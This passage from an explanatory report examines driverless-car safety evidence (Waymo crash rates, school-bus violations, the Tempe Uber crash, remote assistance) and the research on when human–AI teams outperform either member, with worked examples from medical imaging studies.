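But drivers also have to interpret what they see. When a police officer waves a car through a red light, the driver must recognise that the person is an officer, that the wave is meant for this car and that it overrides the light. A traffic light without power looks much like one whose lamps are hidden by glare, but in California every driver must treat the unpowered one as a stop sign. A person standing at the kerb may be about to cross or waiting for a friend. Questions about people's intentions were among the hardest for the models in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*. Driverless cars use specialised software, though,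 so those scores don't measure how often a car misjudges a pedestrian.

### Crashes per million miles

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the newest independent comparison, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. It covers about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024.

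Companies had to report even trivial contacts to the government, while people report only about half of their crashes to the police. The three researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo's driverless cars. They compared Waymo's record with the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways for both.

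| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate compared with people's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| With a non-fatal injury | 14 | 81% lower | 68% to 89% lower |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 61% lower | 41% to 74% lower |
| Hitting the car in front | 2 | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
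| With a cyclist | 3 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |

A driverless car monitors the road constantly, so it should rarely hit the car in front, but it has less control over whether other vehicles hit it. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found this pattern in federal crash reports from all US operators. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two kinds of crash are equally common. The pattern remained when Jang left out the largest operator, but with much more uncertainty.

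Better perception is only part of the explanation. Waymo also designs its cars to keep to the speed limit, and they are never drunk. Crash rates measure the combined effect, so they can't show how much the sensors contribute.

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars. A serious injury is one the police record as incapacitating or fatal. The figures in the last column are calculated as if the human figures were exact, allowing only for chance in Waymo's counts.

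| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo crashes | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag goes off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Data from more miles also give a clearer result for cyclists. Waymo's cars had 9 crashes that injured a cyclist, where human drivers would have had about 65. Among crashes between vehicles, the largest reduction was at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404.

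### Which human drivers?

The two comparisons use different benchmarks. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Teoh and colleagues count only crashes reported to the police and average them over the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier, and adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Its adjustment for location is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on a model of where crashes happen.

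Both benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating them doesn't prove that a Waymo is safer than a sober driver who is paying attention. They also include old cars. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims for Waymo's cars with those for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than the newer cars and 92% fewer than cars of all ages, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

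Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because a taxi on its way to pick someone up has nobody inside to get hurt. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Jang found that someone was injured in 28% of the crashes involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raised the driverless figure to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about two-fifths of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off airbags fell about as much as injury crashes did.

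Other differences between Waymo's driving and people's are harder to remove from the comparison. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of people's, and none of the cities gets much snow. The study recorded no deaths in Waymo's crashes, but human drivers would be expected to have only about one fatal crash in 50 million miles. Other operators don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

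Despite these problems, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver in the same cities. The independent researchers used the less favourable benchmark and still found a large reduction.

### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street and stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and down the other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, describes the manoeuvre in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

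The car had detected the bus, so its error came after perception. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed in December, the software contained a rule against blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. An update released in August changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, which sometimes led it to calculate that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way and to move the car on. A person would know that a bus with its stop arm out is not about to move.

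Waymo changed the software so that waiting for a school bus took priority over keeping out of its way. It updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 24 November, an NHTSA official emailed Waymo about 19 violations that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented. The official asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at school pick-up times and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on the recall on 2 December.

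The violations continued. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin district had counted 23 by late January 2026. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes one on 25 March, along with cases of Waymos driving past lowered railway-crossing arms and going the wrong way on a university campus. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem, because most of the incidents had happened after the update. Waymo responded that it had improved the cars' behaviour and received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

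In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's safety chief says the Austin school district has reduced school bus violations by human drivers from more than 10,000 a year, and that Waymo's cars do better than human drivers. None of the Waymo incidents led to a collision. But comparing total violations means little without knowing how often each group encountered a stopped bus, and Waymo has far fewer cars in the city than Austin residents do.

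A software fault can also affect many more cars than one driver's mistake. The August update reached a whole fleet within weeks. A fix can be sent out as quickly, but it has to work. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks when a company should stop operating if it has proof that its cars are breaking the law. The Austin district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. Koopman points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

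### Braking hard and driving with caution

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph near a primary school in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old girl, who suffered minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, examined video of the crash. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the girl had got out of a car waiting in a queue and hurried across the road.

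Waymo reports that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so a crash at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

This is a good example of the machine's advantage in reaction time, though the human figure comes from the company's own model. The comparison also assumes the person would have entered the same situation at the same speed. A driver who saw a queue of cars outside a school, children nearby and a crossing guard might have expected a child to run out and slowed down beforehand. NHTSA opened an investigation that covers how the cars should behave around schools at drop-off time.

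### A person watching a car that drives

Developers can have a person watch the car and take over when it makes a mistake, as many drivers already do. Cars with Level 2 automation, such as those with Ford's BlueCruise, can steer and control their speed, but the driver has to stay alert. Waymo's cars are Level 4, which means they can drive without human supervision under certain conditions.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge explained why people find it hard to supervise automation. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave the parts they can't automate to people. The operator must then watch the system and take over when it fails.

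People are bad at watching for something that almost never happens, as Mackworth's clock experiments showed. An alarm can help, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. The operator also can't check each decision in time if the computer decides faster or uses more information than a person can.

Taking over is difficult because skills fade without practice, and operators who have not been controlling a process need time to work out what state it is in. They also have to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

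Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, where an operator may have minutes to respond, but a driver may have two seconds. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that supervising a car is monotonous and wears down people's attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

This also complicates the safety statistics for supervised cars. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) cites industry figures of about 1.5 million miles per minor collision for FSD (Supervised), Tesla's driver-assistance system, compared with 0.23 million for the average driver. The paper objects that the average includes many older cars without any safety technology. It also argues that the driver, driver monitoring and takeovers are all part of the system being tested. A low crash rate could therefore mean either that the software drives well or that attentive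 drivers keep correcting it.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. A safety operator sat behind the wheel. The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructed what the software had calculated:

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
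|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other object, alternating | Nowhere or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

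The sensors first detected her when the car was more than 100 metres away. At 44 mph, it needed only about 30 metres of hard braking to stop. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no known movement, even though she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to consider people crossing outside a crosswalk.

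With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was likely. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do because false alarms could make the car brake hard. A warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at about 39 mph. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to keep it from interfering with the test system.

The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB named this failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their growing complacency. Some months before the crash, the company had gone from two people in each car to one.

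Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, and removed the one-second delay. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on, went back to two operators and began monitoring their attention. The last two measures support Bainbridge's argument, since they don't rely on one person's willpower to stay alert. The section on law covers who is legally responsible in such cases.

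### A car that asks for advice

Waymo divides the work differently. The car drives, and when the software can't resolve a situation, it sends a question to a remote assistance agent in an office. The agent can look through the car's cameras, answer the question or suggest a route, but doesn't steer. According to Waymo, the software takes the answer into account along with its own sensor data and remains in control.

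This is a form of deferral, and it spares people hours of watching a car that rarely makes a mistake. But it works only if the software detects that it needs help. In Tempe, the software kept changing its classification, which was a sign that something was wrong, but it had no way of using that sign. According to the recall report, Waymo's cars likewise moved off because the software had calculated that they should.

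Companies publish little about how often their cars need help. Cruise, a Waymo competitor that ended its driverless service in 2023, said that year that its cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time. In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. This ratio suggests that most cars need no help at a given moment, but we can't tell from it how many requests each car sends.

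A remote agent who answers a car's question can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent a question to an agent in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, one of them before the agent answered, according to the NTSB.

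In this case the car acted correctly until a remote agent intervened. The agent may have had a poor view or misread the scene, but the published findings don't explain the mistake. A safer design would treat leaving too early as the worse error, because it could kill a child, while waiting too long delays the car by a minute or so. For example, the car could stay where it was unless the agent and its own sensors both indicated that the bus's signals were off. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has also raised concerns about how companies use remote agents.

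### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

The cars could detect that the lights were off, and Waymo had programmed them to treat such intersections as four-way stops. Waymo later reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. But the software sometimes sent a request for an agent to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution left over from the early days of the service. So many requests came in at once that the agents fell behind, and the cars waited in the road for answers.

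Such a system can become overloaded suddenly. Suppose 1,000 cars each need advice once an hour, and each answer takes an agent 30 seconds. That keeps about eight agents busy, so 12 are enough. Now suppose a power cut means that every car has to stop for advice after every five minutes of driving. Twelve agents can get only 24 cars a minute moving again, and each drives for five minutes before it next stops, so only about 120 cars are moving at any time. The other 880 are waiting, for about 37 minutes each. Keeping nearly all the cars moving would take more than 90 agents.

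Human drivers don't share this weakness because each one decides independently when to cross. Hiring enough agents for the worst day would leave most of them idle on all other days. Waymo instead revised its emergency procedures and began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections with fewer requests for confirmation. Fewer requests shorten the queues but also give people fewer chances to catch a mistake before a car moves.

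## When can a person and a machine together beat the better of the two?

A Waymo was right to stop, but a remote agent's wrong answer sent it past a stopped school bus. Complementarity depends on how often people overrule a machine that is right, compared with how often they correctly overrule one that is wrong. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reduces this comparison to simple arithmetic and applies it to seven studies of doctors.

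### Counting who was right

Each case has a three-digit code showing whether the person's first answer, the machine's answer and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0), in that order. The last two columns show how often each of the eight possible codes, known as reliance patterns, occurred in two of the studies.

| Code | Person | Machine | Final decision | Knee MRI | Colon growths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
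| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | 21 | 540 |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | 202 | 954 |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 111 | right | right | right | 947 | 6,464 |
| All readings | | | | 1,548 | 10,580 |

The final decision is right in 001, 011, 101 and 111. The machine is right in 010, 011, 110 and 111. Since 011 and 111 are on both lists, they cancel when we subtract the machine's accuracy from the team's. If P stands for the share of cases with a given code, then:

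team − machine = P(101) + P(001) − P(010) − P(110)

Now suppose that the final decision never changes an answer on which the person and the machine agree. Then 001 and 110 never occur, and the formula becomes shorter. The same subtraction for the person, who is right in 100, 101, 110 and 111, gives a matching result:

- team − machine = P(101) − P(010)
- team − person = P(011) − P(100)

The team beats the machine only if people are right more often than wrong when they overrule it, a condition called human correction. The team beats the person only if people are right more often than wrong when they defer to the machine. Complementarity, where the team beats both, requires both conditions. If the machine is more accurate than the person, human correction is enough, because a team that beats the machine then also beats the person.

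### Knee scans

In the MRI study, 12 Italian radiologists diagnosed knee scans, saw a simulated machine's answer and then made a final decision. The radiologists alone were right in 76% of readings, the machine in 80%, and the final decisions in 77%. The radiologists overruled the machine correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times, which put them 2.3 percentage points behind it. They lost another 0.6 points on 12 readings in which they changed a diagnosis that matched the machine's, 11 times for the worse.

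The machine made the radiologists one point more accurate, which is augmentation, but together they did not beat the machine alone, as complementarity requires. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* questions why a person should be involved at all when the machine alone would do better, unless law or ethics requires it.

The pair could have done much better. Both were wrong on the same reading only about 5% of the time, so a team that settled every disagreement correctly would have scored about 95%. Their error consistency (κ) works out at about 0.04, which means their mistakes were almost unrelated. But the radiologists couldn't tell when to defer to the machine. They kept their own answer in 440 of 507 disagreements and were right in 46% of those, barely more than the 44% they would have got right by keeping it every time.

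### Colon growths

Doctors in the colonoscopy study gained more from working with the machine than those in the MRI study, although they had less room to improve. Doctors were right in 77% of readings on their own, the machine in 73% and the team in 80%. When doctors overruled the machine, they were right 954 times and wrong 251 times. Their mistakes overlapped with the machine's much more than in the MRI study, with a κ of about 0.36, so even perfect decisions about when to overrule it would have brought the team to only 87%.

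In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022), 21 endoscopists watched 504 video clips of growths and judged whether each was an adenoma, a type that can turn into cancer. The right answers came from laboratory examination of the tissue. At least two weeks later, the endoscopists watched the same clips again, this time with a commercial system's diagnosis on the screen.

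The system's diagnosis could change from frame to frame, and sometimes it showed none. Doctors took this flickering as a sign of doubt, much as they might notice a colleague hesitating. They were right to do so:

| How confident the machine seemed | Machine right | Doctors who disagreed and then followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 67% | 28% |
| Low | 72% | 44% |
| High | 86% | 83% |
| Very high | 91% | 89% |

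The system gave no reasons for its diagnoses. Reverberi and colleagues suggest that showing clearly how reliable the machine is on each case may matter more than explaining how it works.

It is less certain that the team beat the machine. The machine scored 73% when outputs that the doctor found unclear or didn't notice, about one reading in seven, were counted as errors. In many of the 954 cases of "overruling", then, the machine may have given no clear answer to overrule. Without the unclear outputs, its accuracy was 84.9%. When a program rather than a doctor interpreted the display, the machine scored 79.3%, with about 6% of outputs still undecided and counted as errors. Settling those by coin toss would have raised the machine's score to about 82%. The doctors could also answer "uncertain", and settling those answers by coin toss would raise the team's score to only about 81%.

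Some of the doctors' improvement may also come from seeing the clips twice, and the study had no group that watched them twice without the machine's diagnosis. In 418 readings, the doctor and the machine had agreed, but the doctor's final answer was different. These changes account for a fifth of the team's gain over the doctors, and a second look seems a more likely cause of them than the machine's advice. The study is good evidence that doctors can recognise bad advice, but weaker evidence of complementarity.

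### Seven studies and the dominance trap

The table lists both studies with the other five, starting with those in which the machine did best compared with people. The last column shows how often doctors were right when they overruled the machine.

| Study | People | Machine | Team | Right when overruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
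| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Small-bowel inflammation, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colon growths, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

The person and machine together did better than either alone in the three studies in which people were more accurate than the machine, and in none of the other four. Campagner and colleagues call this a dominance trap, in which a strong machine can keep the team from doing better than either alone because people fail to catch its mistakes. They warn that people may come to rely too much on such a machine and stop correcting it.

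In the four studies where the team fell short, doctors kept their own answer in 68–87% of disagreements with the machine, and they would have done better to overrule it less often.

When a person and a machine give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in their accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. If the machine is more accurate, it must be right in most of those cases, and a doctor who overrules it indiscriminately will be wrong more often than right. As the machine improves, it also makes fewer errors, so a doctor of the same skill has fewer chances to correct it.

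In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl described the case for overruling a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. People can correct a machine in such cases because they have information it lacks.

But people also see exceptions where there are none. In the MRI study, the radiologist was right and the machine wrong in 223 readings, and the radiologists kept the correct answer in 202 of them. They also wrongly treated 238 other readings as exceptions.

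Seven studies can't establish how common the trap is. Five of them simulated the machine, so its mistakes may not resemble those of a real system. The spine study used only 12 images and seven surgeons. In the colitis study, the team beat the doctors by 1.6 points, and more than half of that gain came from readings in which the doctor and the machine had agreed on a wrong answer. Ferrario and colleagues object that the usual measure of complementarity ignores the size of a gain and the time and effort it takes. The measure can also hide groups of patients for whom the team does worse.

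### How readily should a person accept advice?

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats accepting advice as a signal detection problem. The hit rate is how often people follow correct advice after getting the answer wrong themselves. The false-alarm rate is how often they follow incorrect advice after getting it right. As with the AI-generated portraits, we can then measure separately how well people tell good advice from bad (d′) and how readily they accept advice in general (the criterion). A neutral criterion is best when the person and the machine are about equally accurate, and people should accept more advice when the machine is more accurate.

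The MRI radiologists did the opposite. Their hit rate was 16% and their false-alarm rate 9%, which gives a d′ of only 0.33 and a criterion of +1.15, a strong bias towards rejecting advice. With the same d′ and the best possible criterion, they would have accepted about 82% of the correct advice and 72% of the incorrect advice, and their final accuracy would have been about 81%, compared with the machine's 80%. Most of their shortfall therefore came from rejecting too much advice, but fixing that alone would have brought almost no complementarity. To gain more, they would have needed to get better at spotting the machine's errors.

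The endoscopists had a hit rate of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 36%, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. That figure includes the unclear outputs, which must have been easier to reject than confident wrong answers.

### When a weaker partner helps

A formula can also combine a person's answer with a machine's, which avoids the problem of people accepting too little advice. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, tested this with 1,200 photographs of animals and objects in 16 categories, each distorted at four levels. The 145 participants named what they saw and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks, retrained to different degrees on distorted pictures, gave every category a score.

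The team's model assumes that each observer forms an internal score for every possible label. The scores vary from picture to picture along a bell curve, but the right label has a higher average. An observer's strength is the size of that advantage, in standard deviations. The scores of two observers are also correlated, because a picture that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. If the person's strength is h, the machine's is m and the correlation is ρ, the formula for the pair can be written as:

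(strength of the pair)² = h² + (m − ρh)² / (1 − ρ²)

The last term is what the machine adds. It is zero when m equals ρh, so a machine with 40% of the person's strength and a correlation of 0.4 adds nothing. A machine weaker than the person can still add a lot if the correlation is low.

Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a network and about 0.7 between two people. Suppose there are only two possible labels, people have a strength of 2 and a machine has a strength of 1.7. The model then gives these accuracies:

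| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Machine alone | 88.5% |
| One person | 92.1% |
| Two people combined | 93.7% |
| One person and the machine combined | 94.2% |

The machine is worse than either person, but pairing a person with it works better than pairing two people because its errors differ more from the person's. A clinic that uses two human readers could therefore replace one of them with a system that is worse than a person, provided the system makes different mistakes from the remaining reader and the clinic combines their answers well.

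Steyvers and colleagues use a stricter standard of complementarity than the rest of this report, requiring a person and a network together to beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. Person-network pairs met this standard only within a fairly narrow band of accuracy. With the correlations the team used to draw the band, the machine's strength has to be between about 0.8 and 1.4 times the person's. AlexNet, a weak network, sometimes fell below the band, and a person then did better with a second person.

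Confidence ratings helped too. On the most distorted pictures, combinations that used the person's and the machine's confidence and corrected for each one's typical mistakes were right 74.8% of the time, compared with 63.6% without any of this information. Asking people how sure they are is an easy way to gain some of that accuracy.

The networks in this experiment are old. Many newer models recognise objects more accurately than people do and make more human-like mistakes, and both changes tend to reduce what a person can add. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar problem outside vision. On several sets of real-world forecasting questions, current models' errors overlapped too much with people's to guarantee a gain from combining them, and prompts designed to make the models produce different errors had little effect.

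### A threshold that no pair can reach

It would be useful to know in advance how much overlap is too much. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, propose a threshold for the correlation between the two sides' errors. Above it, they argue, no rule that uses only the two answers and their confidence can beat the better member. When both sides have the same accuracy a, their formula reduces to:

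threshold = a² / (1 − a)

At an accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing between two answers, the threshold is 0.5. At 80%, it is 0.64 / 0.2, or 3.2. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the threshold rules out nothing at 80%, or at any accuracy above about 62%. Yet the paper's plain-English explanation gives a threshold of 0.8 for two members at 80%. According to a footnote, the formula is exact only near chance, so a hospital can't use it to determine whether its radiologists and software will make a good team.

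The paper's data still support the weaker claim that overlap matters. Among 4,000 person-model pairs that labelled the distorted photographs, those with a correlation below the paper's threshold for 16 categories gained 4.2 points on average, while those above it gained 0.3, which could be due to chance.

### Why no rule works everywhere

Even good confidence ratings don't guarantee that a combination will help. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove this for decisions with two possible answers in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They assume that the person and the machine both give perfectly calibrated probabilities, such as the chance that a scan shows cancer. A fixed rule, such as averaging the two probabilities or following whichever side is more confident, then turns them into a yes or no.

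According to the theorem, any such rule will do worse than the less accurate side in some situations, unless it essentially always follows the same side. A rule that uses only each side's overall accuracy has even less information, so it can't guarantee a gain either.

An example with 18 scans, built by the method used in the proof, shows how this happens:

| Scans | Truth | Doctor's estimate of cancer | Machine's estimate of cancer |
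|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | cancer | 67% | 25% |
| 1 | healthy | 67% | 0% |
| 6 | healthy | 0% | 25% |
| 2 | cancer | 25% | 67% |
| 1 | healthy | 0% | 67% |
| 6 | healthy | 25% | 0% |

The doctor and the machine are both calibrated. The doctor gives a 67% chance of cancer for three scans, two of which show cancer, and 25% for eight others, two of which show cancer. If each calls a scan cancer when the estimate is above 50%, the doctor and the machine each get 15 of the 18 scans right. Averaging their estimates gives 46% for all four cancers, so the average misses all of them and gets only 14 scans right. Following whichever of the two is more confident on each scan gives the same result.

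The table still contains enough information for a perfect score. Whenever one estimate is 67% and the other is 25%, the scan shows cancer. A hospital that had recorded both estimates and the outcome for many earlier patients could find this pattern and get all 18 right. It could not find the pattern from the outcomes and only one side's estimates.

This is why Peng and colleagues conclude that a guaranteed gain needs either independent errors or data on how the two sides' answers relate to each other and to the truth. Steyvers and colleagues had such data because they fitted their model to pictures for which they knew both answers and the right label. The theorem still allows averaging to help often, as it did in the face comparisons by Phillips and colleagues.

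The theorem has one exception that a clinic could use without joint data. One side decides every case, and the other overrules it only when certain. A calibrated observer who is certain is always right, whatever the other side says. Being 95% sure is not enough, because the two sides may disagree in exactly the 5% of cases where the observer is wrong. A person would therefore overrule the machine only for an obvious broken leg.

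People are seldom perfectly calibrated, so a hospital would still have to check how often their corrections are right, even when they feel certain. It can do so only after it learns the outcomes. Ferrario and colleagues point out that complementarity is measured on past cases, and that researchers know little about whether it lasts when the software is updated or people change how they use it.

### A helpful machine that people ignore

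One response to overlapping errors is to train a machine specifically for the cases people find difficult. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) argue in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* that this can backfire. In their model, people follow their own judgement when they feel confident. When they are unsure, the chance that they accept the machine's advice equals the share of confident cases in which it agreed with them.

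Suppose a doctor is right in 60% of the cases where she is unsure. Machine A is right in 80% of those cases and agrees with her in 95% of the cases where she is confident. Machine B is right in 90% of the cases where she is unsure but agrees with her in only 60% of the others. Suppose also that, when unsure, she follows each machine's advice as often as it agrees with her when she is confident. Her accuracy in those uncertain cases then becomes 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 60%, or 79%, with A and 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%, or 78%, with B. B helps her slightly less, even though it is more accurate in these cases, because she follows its advice less often.

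Amin and colleagues propose using two models, one trained to agree with people where they are confident and the other to be right where they are unsure. A program chooses which model gives advice. In their image-recognition test, this raised team accuracy by up to 9% compared with an ordinary model. But agreeing with a confident person is harmful when that person is wrong, because a warning might have prompted them to look again. The test used real people's accuracy and confidence, but used a formula to determine whether they accepted the advice.

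## What do experts do with a machine's reading of an image?

In experiments, people usually do better with a machine's advice than without it, but on average the two together do worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found this by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that had measured people alone, the machine alone and both together.

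The analysis uses Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, to put different tests on one scale. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of +0.64 means the average person with help scores higher than about 74% of people working without it.

| People and machine together, compared with | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 to +0.74 |
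| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the machine was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

So augmentation was common, but complementarity appeared mainly where people were better than the machine. In one experiment, participants used a machine that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the machine. On spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the machine, so they would have done better to accept its every answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. The arithmetic behind the dominance trap may also explain part of this pattern.

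The results varied greatly between experiments, and the participants included doctors, students and paid internet workers. In more than 95% of cases, a person received the machine's advice and then made the final decision, so the averages are weak evidence about other ways of sharing the work. The estimated gain over people alone may also be too high, because there were signs that studies without such a gain were less likely to be published. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such signs for the comparison with whichever did better alone, the person or the machine.

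### Chest X-rays with a second opinion

Radiologists in a large experiment moved their estimates towards a machine's without becoming more accurate on average. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists, most through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients and estimated the probability of each disease. Depending on the round, they saw the X-ray alone or with the machine's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Some radiologists read the same patients' X-rays with and without the machine's probabilities, so the researchers could measure how each person's estimates changed.

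The average opinion of five chest specialists counted as the correct answer, because many of these conditions have no definitive test. By this standard, the machine had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the machine's probabilities, their estimates moved 18% closer to the machine's but no closer to the specialists' answers. Seeing the clinical history, which the machine didn't have, reduced their error by 4%.

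Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Radiologists improved when the machine gave a disease a very low probability, and got worse when it gave an intermediate one. The machine also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but those who had been confident that nothing was wrong did worse with it.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines evidence correctly. Odds are the chance that a disease is present divided by the chance that it is absent. The machine's prediction should multiply the radiologist's odds by some number, called the likelihood ratio. The model allows people to give each source too much or too little weight:

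log(new odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds)

For an ideal reader, b and d are both 1. In the version that fitted the radiologists best, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so they gave the machine far too little weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the machine's prediction should multiply those odds by 8. Her estimate should rise to 67%, but with these weights it rises only to 34%.

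Giving good advice too little weight wastes some of it, but can't by itself make a radiologist less accurate than they would be without it, because the estimate still moves in the right direction. The losses came instead from radiologists treating the machine's prediction as independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same X-ray.

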